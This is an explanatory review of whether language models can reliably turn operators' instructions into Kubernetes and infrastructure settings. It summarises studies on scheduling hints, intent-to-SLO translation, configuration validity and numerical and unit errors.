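# Can language models be trusted to control critical computing infrastructure?

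## What does it mean for a language model to control computing infrastructure?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. Language models are most familiar as chatbots, but engineers now also connect them to the data-centre programs that place workloads on machines, configure networks and repair cloud services. Some of these programs are critical computing infrastructure, meaning that many other services depend on them. Whether a model can be trusted with such a program depends on what the program does, how much authority the model has over it, and what the model can do besides write fluently.

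### Schedulers, configuration files and operators

A large online service runs on a cluster, a group of machines that share the work. A program called the scheduler assigns each job to a machine and sets when it runs. *Cluster Workload Allocation* (Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko, 2026) describes the scheduler as among the most critical components of any large computing environment. Kubernetes, which Google originally designed, is widely used open-source software that includes such a scheduler. Kubernetes calls each machine a node. Its scheduler places Pods on nodes, and each Pod is one or more containers (packaged programs) that run together.

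According to the Kubernetes documentation, the scheduler chooses a node for a Pod in two steps. It first filters out the nodes that cannot run the Pod, such as those without enough spare memory. It then scores the remaining nodes and picks the highest-scoring one, at random if several tie. If no node passes the filter, the Pod waits.

Filtering applies hard constraints and rules out any node that doesn't meet them. Scoring applies soft preferences to rank the remaining nodes. For example, a graphics-heavy program may need a particular type of graphics processor (Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko), whereas a lightly loaded node or one close to its data only helps it run better. A mistake about a preference usually slows the program or wastes energy, but a mistake about a constraint can leave it waiting forever or running on a node where it cannot work.

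People state these requirements in a configuration file, a text with named fields and a rigid format. This fragment, from a sample in Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, covers one container:

```
resources:
  requests:
    memory: "64Mi"
    cpu: "250m"
  limits:
    memory: "128Mi"
    cpu: "500m"
```

The request is the amount that the scheduler counts when it looks for a node, and the limit is the most the container is allowed to use while it runs. A container that reaches its processor limit slows down, whereas the operating system may kill one that exceeds its memory limit. "Mi" stands for mebibytes (one mebibyte is 1,048,576 bytes), and "250m" of processor is a quarter of one core. After a memory figure, "m" means thousandths of a byte, so "400m" of memory is a request for 0.4 bytes. Kubernetes accepts this suffix, but according to its documentation, anyone who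 types it probably meant 400 mebibytes or megabytes.

The operator is the person who writes and changes such files, watches the running system and repairs it. *Intent-based System Design and Operation* (Anand, Irvene et al., 2025), a paper largely from Microsoft, lists detecting incidents, limiting their damage and tracing their causes among the tasks that still take much manual effort. Operators often work from troubleshooting guides that other people wrote, and in a large system no single operator fully understands what is happening.

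Errors spread in such a system because unrelated services share the same machines and scheduler. The Kubernetes documentation describes a Pod that keeps files in memory and has no memory limit, so it can use up all the memory on its node. The scheduler counts only the memory that Pods request, so it may keep placing other Pods there. When memory runs short, the operating system starts killing processes, and Kubernetes is likely to evict any Pod with a container above its own request, including a neighbour whose configuration was otherwise fine. Errors can also spread through templates. When an operator edits a service's template, a controller program replaces the running Pods with new ones built from it, so one wrong figure ends up in every copy. A fault in the scheduler's rules could affect every job in the cluster.

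### Four roles for a model

How much harm a wrong answer from a model can do depends on what stands between the answer and the machines.

As an adviser, a model explains a setting or proposes a command, and a person decides whether to follow the advice. The model's errors do damage only when somebody acts on them.

As a translator, a model turns an operator's sentence into structured settings that conventional software carries out, which researchers call intent translation. Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko built a prototype that they describe as a research artifact not ready for production. A developer can ask it in plain English for a powerful machine in Europe that is preferably not overloaded. The model converts the request into a fixed set of intents, and ordinary code uses those to score the nodes. Because the model handles only soft preferences, a misunderstanding puts the job on a worse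 machine among those that have already passed the filter. Errors would not be limited in this way if the model wrote memory limits or the number of copies.

A language model used as a diagnostician reads the records a running system produces and tries to identify what has gone wrong. Anand and colleagues propose giving a model a summary of measurements, logs and traces, along with the relevant code and documentation. Cloud systems can produce petabytes of logs a day, so much of the difficulty is in choosing what to show the model. A wrong diagnosis doesn't change the system by itself, but it can lead the people on duty to repair the wrong component.

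An agent is a language model that can call tools and change a system over several steps. Llexus, a tool that Anand and colleagues describe, uses agents to turn human-written troubleshooting guides into executable plans that run when a new incident occurs. An error by the model can directly change the system, and the next step starts from the changed system.

One and the same model can fill all four roles, sometimes within one incident. The permissions that its operators grant it make the difference.

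### Formal and functional competence

A model that answers an operator in faultless English can seem to have understood the request even when it has not. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) call the step from "good at language" to "good at thought" a fallacy. They trace it to everyday life, where fluent sentences come from people who can also think. To avoid it, they distinguish two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities: which strings are words, how words combine, and which verb form goes with which subject. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in real situations. It draws on capacities that are not specific to language, namely formal reasoning (including mathematics), world knowledge, keeping track of a changing situation,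 and social reasoning.

Mahowald and colleagues treat knowledge of grammar and of what words and their combinations mean as formal competence, and general conceptual knowledge as functional competence. Knowing what "at least 12" means would then be formal competence, and working out how much memory 12 copies of a program need would be functional.

Their main evidence comes from the human brain. The regions that respond when people read or hear sentences do not respond when people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or read computer code. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. In models, the two competences also seem to develop at different times. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed the open model OLMo 2 through its training. Within 25 billion tokens (word pieces) of text,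 the model scored above 80% on BLiMP, a test built from pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. It needed at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance on false-belief tasks, which ask what a character who has missed some event believes. This result covers only one model and one functional skill. The arithmetic failures that Mahowald and colleagues report come from GPT-3 and GPT-4 and are weak evidence about current models.

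Formal competence is also uneven. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) found that models were near perfect on some grammatical phenomena and well below chance on others, and that more training text alone did not close the gaps. For functional competence, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which scores varied widely between domains and were well below human scores overall. It expects memory and tools to change these results.

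*Limits for learning with Language Models* (Asher, Bhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that reasoning is part of knowing a language, so the two cannot be cleanly separated. Its example is a robot ordered to tighten every screw of a door, never to walk on an aeroplane wing, and to stop drilling immediately if certain conditions hold. To obey, the robot has to draw inferences from "every", "never", "stop" and "if", and getting them mostly right is not good enough. These inferences need no mathematics and few facts about the world. They are part of what the words mean, so a speaker who cannot draw them does not fully know the words.

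Asher and colleagues add a proof that a language model cannot learn the full meaning of "every". They represent a possible world as a list recording whether each object is blue, so "every object is blue" is true of the lists with no exceptions. They count a model as having learned the word if training raises the probabilities of exactly those lists above a fixed threshold. But a model computes the probability of a list by multiplying the probabilities of its successive parts, so the product shrinks as the list grows and eventually falls below any threshold. The result depends on their definition of learning, which is open to doubt because a model could give a long list a low probability and still judge correctly whether it contains an exception. The proof also does not give the length at which a given model fails, so it cannot be used to predict how a model will handle 12 copies of a program,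 and the robot example does not depend on the proof.

Other critics question the evidence from the brain. Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, point out that damage can separate two abilities that develop and work together in healthy people. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for this separation in five models. For each of ten tasks, half of them formal and half functional, they isolated the circuit, the small part of the network that is enough to perform the task. Formal circuits overlapped little with functional ones, but they also overlapped little with each other, which counts against a single language module. However, when tested on tasks other than their own, formal circuits did better on formal tasks than on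 functional ones.

Engineers can use the distinction even if no separate module in the brain or the network corresponds to it. *Large Language Models* (2023) also calls it useful whether or not it has a neural basis. The distinction helps in interpreting test results, because a good score on grammar is no evidence of how well a model handles quantities or deadlines. The unqualified term "linguistic competence" is best kept for the ability to understand and produce language, as distinct from the ability to calculate, plan or act correctly on what somebody said. The objection of Asher and colleagues still matters in practice, because an operator's sentence contains many small words that determine the correct action.

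### An example instruction

Consider an operator who types the following:

> "From 01:30 on Sunday 14 March 2027, New York time, keep at least 12 copies of the payment service running for 90 minutes, each with 512 MiB of memory."

The words in the instruction are simple, but a model can still misread them and produce a well-formed output whose value, unit, time, limit or scope differs from the instruction's. A program that checks only the file's format will accept that output. A misreading can occur in six parts of the instruction.

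| Part | Words | Possible misreading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | "12", "512" | A different number, such as 10 copies left over from an earlier request |
| Unit | "MiB" | Megabytes ("M") or thousandths of a byte ("m") in place of mebibytes ("Mi") |
| Limit | "at least" | Exactly 12, or at most 12 |
| Start | "From 01:30 on Sunday 14 March 2027, New York time" | 01:30 in Coordinated Universal Time, the time zone that many servers use |
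| Duration | "for 90 minutes" | The wrong end time, or no end at all |
| Scope | "of the payment service", "each" | Copies of another service, or 512 MiB for all 12 copies together |

Some of these mistakes would stay hidden for a while. If the model turns "at least 12" into "at most 12", the service runs normally until customers need a thirteenth copy. The model also has to account for New York's clocks changing that night when it sets the end time. Every requirement in the sentence is a hard constraint, so a model that treated the 12 copies as a target would change the requirement even though it kept the number.

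The sentence also leaves two things open that a careful colleague would ask about, and a model can get them wrong without misreading anything. The operator does not say whether 512 MiB is the request or the limit. It is also unclear what "each" covers if a copy consists of several containers, since Kubernetes lets people set memory for a single container or for a whole Pod.

### Three positions

One position is that language models are unfit for this work without separate symbolic reasoning, meaning conventional programs that calculate and plan by explicit rules. Mahowald and colleagues lean towards such a division of labour, although they write about humanlike language use, not data centres. Asher and colleagues doubt that outside modules would be enough. The example gives a reason for this doubt, because a calculator that is wrongly given "512 MB" will calculate correctly from the wrong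 input.

Another position is that language models are fit to serve as translators if conventional software checks their output before it takes effect. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) sketches such a design, in which language models translate the operator's intent, agents choose the actions, and a simulation of the infrastructure tests each action before the real system carries it out.

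The most confident position is that models are already useful as agents in production, with permission to make changes. Anand and colleagues are more cautious. They believe that full automation of cloud systems is now close, but still ask for robust verification and careful human oversight, partly because language models struggle with numerical and logical reasoning.

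## How accurately do models turn an operator's sentence into machine settings?

Of the four roles, the translator's requires the least skill beyond understanding language. The operator has already chosen the numbers, and the model only has to find them in the sentence and put them into the right fields. Capable models get most of this right, but their exact accuracy is harder to establish because many researchers test whether the output is a valid file and fewer test whether its values match the sentence. Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko did check the values when they tested their Kubernetes prototype.

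### From a written hint to a score for each machine

In the prototype, a developer attaches a hint in ordinary language to a Pod. Kubernetes filters out unsuitable nodes as usual and sends the rest to an add-on program, which passes the hint to a model in a long prompt. The prompt lists 25 intents, the only ones the scheduler can act on. Some, such as a preference for solid-state drives, need no further detail. Others need a value, which Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko call metadata, such as a minimum number of processor cores or a list of regions to avoid.

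The model answers in JSON, a text format made of named fields. For each intent it finds, it gives the value, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a strength. The strength is 1.5 if the developer used a word like "must" or "critical", 0.5 for a word like "prefer" or "maybe", and 1.0 otherwise. In an earlier version, the model could pick any strength within a range, but it did this so badly that Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko limited it to these three values.

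Ordinary code does the rest. It scores each node by adding up one term per intent:

```
score = sum over intents of (100 / number of intents) × confidence × strength × fit
```

For most intents, fit is 1 if the node has what the developer wanted and 0 if it doesn't. A node the developer wanted to avoid gets −2. If the developer wanted the copies spread out, fit is a fraction that is largest for the nodes already running the fewest copies. The code then rescales the results so that the highest-scoring node gets 100 and every other node gets between 1 and 99.

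Suppose a developer writes that a job must have a graphics processor (GPU) and would ideally have a solid-state drive, and the model assigns full confidence to both. Each intent starts with 50 points, which are multiplied by its strength. A node with only the GPU scores 50 × 1.5 = 75, and a node with only the drive scores 50 × 0.5 = 25. If the model wrongly gives both intents a strength of 1.0, the two nodes tie at 50, and the code picks the one whose name comes first alphabetically.

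### Results on 314 hints

Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko paired 314 hints with hand-written correct answers. Some hints express the same intent in different words. For example, "needs a GPU" and "this is a CUDA job" should both lead to the GPU intent, since CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its graphics processors. Other hints combine several intents or vary the urgency. The last group, which includes empty lines and gibberish, contains nothing to act on, so the correct answer is an empty result.

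They ran eleven models from five companies on these hints, along with a conventional program that matches keywords and fixed phrases. They used two main measures. Subset accuracy is the share of hints for which a model found exactly the right set of intents, regardless of their values. One missing or extra intent makes the whole hint wrong. Metadata value accuracy is the share of extracted quantities and names that match the correct answer. A third measure covers the strengths. The table gives the results for the keyword program and six of the models.

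| System | Subset accuracy | Metadata value accuracy (correct / total) | Strength accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keyword matching | 29.62% | 78.67% (59 / 75) | 73.28% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 22.61% | 66.91% (91 / 136) | 41.33% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 78.03% | 94.57% (209 / 221) | 52.40% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 93.63% | 94.40% (236 / 250) | 67.85% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 93.63% | 95.22% (239 / 251) | 64.64% |
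| Mistral Pixtral Large | 95.86% | 93.75% (240 / 256) | 71.79% |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 97.45% | 91.89% (238 / 259) | 71.79% |

The best model on intents, Nova Premier, got 306 of the 314 hints right, while the keyword program got 93. A list of phrases can't cover all the ways people say the same thing. But the smallest models did worse than the keyword program, so only the larger models have this advantage. Nova Pro also got 93.62% of a small set of Spanish hints right and 90.32% of a small German set.

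The value scores are harder to interpret because the totals differ between models. A value apparently enters the total only if the system has detected its intent, which would explain how the keyword program scored 78.67% on values despite missing about two thirds of the intents. Claude 3 Sonnet has the highest percentage, but it extracted only one more correct value than Nova Premier (239 against 238), so its lead comes almost entirely from its smaller total. None of the measures gives the share of hints for which the intents, values and strengths were all correct, which is the number an operator would most want to know.

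### What went wrong in the remaining cases

Some errors occur when the developer doesn't give a number. For example, a developer can write "high memory" and the model will enter 1.0. The scheduler treats this as a preference for nodes with at least one gigabyte, which almost every node has, so the request has no effect. The prompt is partly responsible, because it instructs the model to enter 1.0 whenever it can't confidently extract a number. Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko added this rule because stricter instructions had led models to leave out more values. The rule keeps the output complete, but it also makes the 1.0 look like a number the developer gave.

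Models also had trouble with lists, sometimes replacing the names of specific regions with a general term like "Asia" or "Europe". In another example from the study, a developer wants to avoid the zones us-east-1a and us-east-1b, and the model returns "us-east-1", the name of the whole region. This doesn't match either zone's label, so the scheduler keeps using both.

Models were worst at judging strength, which is whether the operator's wording expresses a hard constraint ("must") or a soft preference ("prefer"). Even the best models were right only 71.79% of the time, although the prompt listed which words count as strong and which as weak. The keyword program did slightly better, at 73.28%, though presumably on the fewer intents that it had detected. Conventional code is well suited to looking up a word in a short list. The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a model for hard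 constraints, because a model that misjudges strength can mistake a requirement for a preference.

### The placement tests

Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko then connected Nova Pro to a small simulated cluster with eight working nodes and compared its placements with those of standard Kubernetes in six scenarios. Both systems placed every Pod correctly in four of them, including one that required spreading six copies evenly over two zones and one that required putting a burst of 20 copies on a single node. The prototype's advantage in these four was convenience, because the developer wrote a sentence instead of a nested block of configuration.

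The largest difference appeared when the developer wanted a network speed of at least 100 gigabits per second (Gbps). One node had that speed and the others had 10 Gbps. The prototype put all six copies on the fast node. Standard Kubernetes, with an equivalent soft preference, put only one there because its other scoring rules outweighed the preference.

This test shows that the model extracted "100" and that the number reached the scheduler intact. Kubernetes had the right number too, so the test doesn't show that the model interpreted the request more accurately. The prototype won because Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko had given its scores the maximum weight and switched off several of the standard scoring rules. They note that standard Kubernetes works as expected if the operator writes the speed as a hard constraint.

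The last scenario gave contradictory hints, to put all Pods on one node and to spread them across all zones. Standard Kubernetes placed one Pod and left the other waiting, whereas the prototype added up the scores and placed both. The comparison is uneven because the standard configuration made both hints hard constraints, while the prototype treated them as preferences. Which outcome is better is also debatable, since an operator who sees a waiting Pod can tell that something is wrong with the request, while the prototype's compromise hides the problem. Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko list this behaviour as a known limitation of the prototype.

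### How far the results carry over

The system is probably less accurate on new hints than these figures suggest. Over several rounds, Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko used the 314 hints to find failures and adjusted the prompt to fix them. They then reported the scores on the same hints. A separate set of hints, kept aside until the end, would have shown how much of the improvement was specific to the test. Most of the hints also contain only one or two intents, fewer than the payment-service instruction contains. And even if a model got every prompt right, a few hundred prompts would be too few to establish the very low error rates that people expect of critical components.

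However, the models tested are old. Claude 3 Sonnet dates from early 2024, and a current model might make fewer of these mistakes.

The prototype handles only soft preferences, so its errors can do little harm, but it also can't enforce a "must." In the GPU scenario, the hint was that the job must run on nodes with GPUs, and all six copies did. But if the GPU node had been full, the filter would have removed it and the prototype would have placed the job on a node without a GPU, whereas a hard constraint would have made the job wait.

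An error can still reach many Pods at once. The model takes about a second to answer, so the prototype stores each answer, right or wrong, and reuses it for every Pod with the same hint. Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko conclude that such a system needs human-readable records and strict validation of the output's format. Format validation would catch a missing field, but not the 1.0 or the wrong region name.

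### Valid files with wrong values

Many other translation tests check only the format of the output. In *Investigating Neurosymbolic AI for Intent-based Service Management*, Colombi, Cavicchi and colleagues (2025) had small open models turn descriptions of services into JSON. A solver (a program that searches for solutions to a set of rules) then used the JSON to work out where the services could be placed. The researchers counted an output as correct if it had the required fields, the right data types and legal values, such as a positive number for a processor requirement. They did not assess whether the output matched the operator's intent because they found this too difficult.

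A model can easily fix errors in its output format. Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters, produced valid JSON in only 6% of first attempts. When a checking program sent the error message back to the model, the figure rose to 100% by the second attempt. This kind of feedback doesn't help with wrong values, such as 40 processor cores where the operator wanted 4.

Research on Kubernetes manifests, the configuration files that describe Pods and services, has often measured text similarity as well as checking format. In *A Perspective on LLM Data Generation with Few-shot Examples*, a study of a system called KGen, Angi, Nedoshivina and colleagues (2025) had models describe existing manifests in words and then rebuild them from the descriptions. They checked that each rebuilt file was valid and measured how closely its text resembled the original. One of their four measures was edit distance,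 the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other.

Similarity is a poor guide to whether a configuration is safe. Changing "512Mi" to "512m" takes two edits, so two versions of a 1,000-character file would still be 99.8% alike. But the memory request would fall from 512 mebibytes to about half a byte. Harmlessly reordering the fields would lower the similarity score far more. The same problem can also affect a model's training. In *BRAT*, Angi, Nedoshivina and colleagues (2026) built 10,000 pairs of descriptions and manifests for a follow-up system, and kept a pair if the rebuilt manifest was valid and at least 80% similar to the original. A manifest with wrong numbers could easily pass that threshold. They trained a small model on the pairs and reported an average improvement of 110% over the untrained version. The training descriptions also averaged about 1,000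 tokens, much longer than an operator would normally type.

*Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation* (2026) used a stricter test. It put manifests through four levels of validation, and 91.5% passed in the best run. Most of the remaining errors were structural, such as a field in the wrong part of the file.

Researchers have studied the difference between valid and correct output longest in infrastructure-as-code, where engineers describe servers, networks and permissions in text files and a tool such as Terraform creates them. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) summarises two benchmarks. In IaC-Eval, many of the models' Terraform scripts were valid but did not produce the requested infrastructure. In the later Multi-IaC-Eval, syntax was no longer the main obstacle for leading models.

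*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) compared seven models on 17 tasks and recorded separately whether the script was valid, whether Terraform could work out a plan from it, and whether it met security rules. None of the three results reliably predicted the others. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) similarly has one score for edits that fit into an existing set of files and another for edits that pass tests of the resulting resources, including their permissions and configuration.

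The benchmarks can be wrong as well. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) ran IaC-Eval's reference answers and found that only 89% passed Terraform's initial step and 59% passed the planning step. A model that reproduced every reference answer exactly would have failed the planning step about four times in ten, so low scores on IaC-Eval are partly due to errors in the benchmark.

Two studies tested newer models on a related task, repairing faulty Kubernetes files. In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026), GPT-5.4 corrected 44.38% of the files when given only the file itself. When the prompt also included the type of error, all five models in the study corrected more than 80%. The models seem to have had more trouble finding the mistake than fixing it. In *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus repaired all of the Kubernetes items, but there were only 20. Neither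 study measures how accurately a model transfers a number from an operator's sentence into a setting.

### A test that scores every value

Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026) tested translation more strictly in *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* An SLO, or service-level objective, is a measurable requirement such as "at least 4 processor cores". They gave ten open models 716 requests for placing a service on a six-node Kubernetes cluster, along with a snapshot of the cluster's state. An SLO counted as correct only if everything in it matched the reference, including what it measured, the comparison ("at least" or "at most"), the value and the unit. Most of the misreadings in the payment-service table would fail this test, though the test has no times or durations.

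Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, had the best result, with an F1 score of 0.943. F1 combines the share of the model's SLOs that were correct with the share of the required SLOs that it found. Exact match, the share of requests for which the whole set of SLOs was right, was 0.879, so even the best model's output had something missing, added or wrong for about one valid request in eight. F1 gives credit for partly correct sets, but an operator needs the whole set to be right, because one wrong limit among four still leads to the wrong configuration.

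The same Gemma model did much better when the prompt included three worked examples and told it to reason step by step. With instructions alone, it had an exact-match score of 0.403, less than half its best. Other models depended much less on these additions. Qwen3.5-9B, from Alibaba, reached 0.835 with instructions alone.

All ten models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Ahmed and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning modes. The only larger system they cite for comparison is a 2026 pipeline that uses GPT-4.1 mini and had an F1 score of 0.941 on the same requests. Today's largest models may well do better, but these results can't show by how much.

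### Values and facts that the operator did not state

Ahmed and colleagues found that models made more errors when they had to look up a value than when the operator stated it. The four Qwen and Gemma models had F1 scores between 0.919 and 0.997 when the operator stated the threshold. The scores fell to between 0.688 and 0.739 when the operator asked for something like the node with the lowest memory use, which required looking up the figure in the snapshot.

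In one of these cases, Qwen3.5-9B found the correct node's row but read the wrong column, so it wrote the node's storage use, 18.0%, instead of its memory use, 34.27%. The output was a plausible percentage in the right field, so its format would not have revealed the error. A conventional program can look up such a minimum without error, and Ahmed and colleagues recommend using one to check these values.

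The test also included 195 requests that no system should carry out, because they were ambiguous, contradictory, garbled or about something that the cluster doesn't measure. The correct response to each was an empty list, and the best setup rejected 191 of them. The stronger models easily caught contradictory numbers, such as a use below 40% and above 80%, once they had examples and room to reason. Requests that a service run both at the edge (on machines near its users) and in the cloud were harder. With instructions alone, no model rejected any of the 12 such requests, and no setup rejected more than 10.

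Across all models and prompts, 43% of the responses to invalid requests contained SLOs. Most often, the model kept a part of the request that it could interpret and dropped the rest without comment. In 363 responses, it wrote down both halves of a contradiction. The Kubernetes prototype's compromise between packing and spreading is the same kind of failure, although the scoring code made that compromise, not the model.

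Network operators face a similar problem, and mistakes can affect security. Zhang, Hu and Gu (2026), in *NetInspector*, studied requests such as giving the engineering department access to a file server. A model has to translate the request into a policy, then check that it doesn't violate an existing one. They scored the translations with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. GPT-4o scored 0.13 with instructions alone. A version of GPT-4.1 that they trained on such requests scored 0.86 in their results table but 0.67 in their text. ROUGE-1 has the same flaw as edit distance, because writing "deny" instead of "allow" reverses the policy but changes only one word.

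When the models checked requests against existing policies, they missed between 35% and 48% of the violations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this more to missing facts than to poor logic. For example, a new rule may open a server to a large group while an old rule blocks a subgroup. The operator's sentence doesn't show this conflict, and a model can find it only by working out who belongs to which group. When Zhang and colleagues made the model retrieve the relevant facts from a live description of the network before deciding, the share of missed violations fell by more than 30 percentage points. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, and the requests were synthetic.

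## How often do models get quantities and units wrong?

Copying a number such as "512" from an operator's sentence into a memory field is about the easiest numerical task for a model, and the larger models in the Kubernetes prototype got roughly 92 to 95% of such values right. Converting the number to another unit, comparing it with another number or calculating the total for 12 copies is harder. Error rates on these harder tasks range from under 1% to more than half, depending on the model, how the number is written and how much working the model writes out before it answers.

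### How a number reaches the model

Before a language model processes text, a conventional program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed list. The model receives each token's position in that list instead of the individual characters. It has learned a long row of numbers, called an embedding, for each position, and it calculates with these rows. The list does not encode that "10" is one more than "9", so the model has to learn this from its training text. The model writes its answer one token at a time, adding each to the text so far before picking the next.

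Many tokenisers build their list of tokens with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the two adjacent fragments that appear together most often in a large sample of text. This suits words better than numbers, because how often two digits appear together has nothing to do with their place value. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a review of the field, gives the example of 12345, which may be common enough to get its own token, while the tokeniser splits 12346 into "123" and "46". The "123" in 12346 stands for 12,300.

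Some developers have replaced this with fixed rules for digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models give every digit its own token, whereas newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for each number of one to three digits. With these larger tokens, the way a long number is split depends on which end the splitting starts from. For example, 1048576, the number of bytes in a mebibyte, becomes "104", "857" and "6" when split from the left, but "1", "048" and "576", the groups people mark with commas, when split from the right.

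Such cuts could cause mistakes. When a model compares 9.11 with 9.9, the last tokens may be "11" and "9", and 11 is larger than 9 even though 9.11 is smaller than 9.9. When it copies a long number, it has to reproduce several tokens in the right order, and a mistake in any of them changes the value. Unit conversion can replace every token. Converting 3630 centimetres to 36.3 metres only moves the decimal point, but if digits are grouped from the left into tokens of up to three, "3630" consists of "363" and "0", while "36.3" consists of "36", "." and "3".

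### What experiments on tokens have shown

Adding commas to numbers changes how a tokeniser splits them without changing the model, so it provides good evidence that the splits matter. Commas force the tokeniser to group digits from the right, and *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which they improved integer arithmetic by up to 20%. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that some models did at least as well with commas as without them, while accuracy with other number formats was generally lower. Most models still handled formatted numbers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently badly with them.

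Other researchers trained small models from scratch to isolate the effect. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, taught models to add three-digit numbers, such as 347 + 231 = 578. Some models read and wrote each number as one token, some used a token per digit, and others read numbers one way and wrote them the other way. A model that writes 578 as one token must work out all three digits at once, and an error in training doesn't show it which digit was wrong. A model that writes separate digits gets a correction for each. (The digits ran in reverse order, so that the model could carry as people do on paper.)

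The models that wrote single digits learned quickly and reliably, however they read the numbers, and those that wrote whole numbers did not. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that tokenisation affects arithmetic mainly through the output, but their accuracy figures suggest that the input matters too. In the five most accurate saved versions of each type of model that wrote whole numbers, accuracy was 98.9% if the model read separate digits and 85.3% if it read whole numbers.

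*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports a similar experiment with six-digit addition. When the tokeniser split numbers into groups of three digits, the model learned embeddings that revealed a group's last digit and whether it was even. When most numbers were single tokens, the embeddings revealed neither.

These experiments show that tokenisation can change how well a model learns arithmetic, but not that it causes the mistakes of the large models an operator would use. Ni attributes the 9.11 error to tokenisation and points out that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 begin to fail at different number lengths on different tasks. But these models also differ in their training data and in many other ways. The 9.11 error could equally come from the training text, because version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning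 and found that only about 10% reported how the models tokenise numbers, so most published comparisons can't establish whether tokenisation is the cause either.

### The same quantity in different notations

Researchers can measure how often notation leads to errors without knowing the cause. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) used a program to generate 3,600 short word problems with exact answers. The program then rewrote the numbers without changing the quantities. For example, 0.5 became 1/2, 25% became 0.25, 12 became "twelve", 8,230 became 8.23 × 10³, and 2 metres became 200 centimetres. Each of the five kinds of rewriting produced 1,000 more questions.

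Atta-Duncan gave the questions to five systems: the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the 9-billion-parameter version at two levels of compression, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. All are open models, much smaller or more compressed than the best commercial ones. GPT-OSS-20B used a little built-in reasoning, and the others had theirs switched off. The table shows the share of correct answers, and its last two columns show the same answers scored in two ways.

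| System | Original wording | Smaller unit | Fractions | Scientific notation, strict format | Scientific notation, format corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 99.8% | 91.5% | 34.7% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5% | 99.7% | 92.8% | 14.5% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.0% | 22.6% | 88.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 1.7% | 98.8% |
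| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 69.9% | 87.4% | 0.5% | 99.6% |

Percentages and number words made little difference. The share of problems that a system solved in every version, a stricter measure, ranged from 84.8% for Mistral Small 4 to 98.1% for GPT-OSS-20B.

In the unit test, each problem gave its quantities in a smaller unit but still asked for the answer in the original one. The Qwen systems had almost no trouble with this. Mistral Small 4 solved 98.0% of the 1,000 problems in their original units but only 69.9% after the change. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 differed from the correct one by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by a factor of 100 and 99 by a factor of 1,000.

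In one problem, a carpenter cuts 11 boards of 330 centimetres each, and the model must give the total length in metres. Mistral Small 4 correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres, then answered "3630 meters", which was in the correct format. Atta-Duncan notes that many of the errors fit this pattern, in which the model attaches the new unit to the old number, but that we can't tell from the outputs what happened inside the model.

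Accuracy depended strongly on the task. Mistral Small 4 got 98.0% right when it had to combine two volumes but 44.3% when it had to multiply a length. Its typical response to a unit question was 11 tokens long, hardly more than the answer itself, while the Qwen systems typically wrote between 168 and 205 tokens. Working out the conversion in writing may have helped the Qwen systems, though the study did not test this.

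Larger models can also lose track of units. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the beginning of a solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. Some of these partial solutions switched units correctly, for instance by giving 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes when the question asked for hours. This lowered accuracy by more than 5% even in mid-sized models, though with only 100 problems of each type, a difference of that size is a handful of answers. Incorrect sums in the partial solutions lowered small models' accuracy far more than unit changes did, but affected larger models much less.

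### Correct values in the wrong format

The lowest scores in Atta-Duncan's table, those for scientific notation, mostly reflect how the models formatted their answers rather than misreadings. The prompt asked for a final line with a number and a unit but did not specify how to write the number. The scoring program accepted "1.494e4" but rejected "1.494 x 10^4", the form people normally use and the models usually gave. When Atta-Duncan had the program convert such answers to the accepted form and score them again, Mistral Small 4 went from 5 correct answers out of 1,000 to 996.

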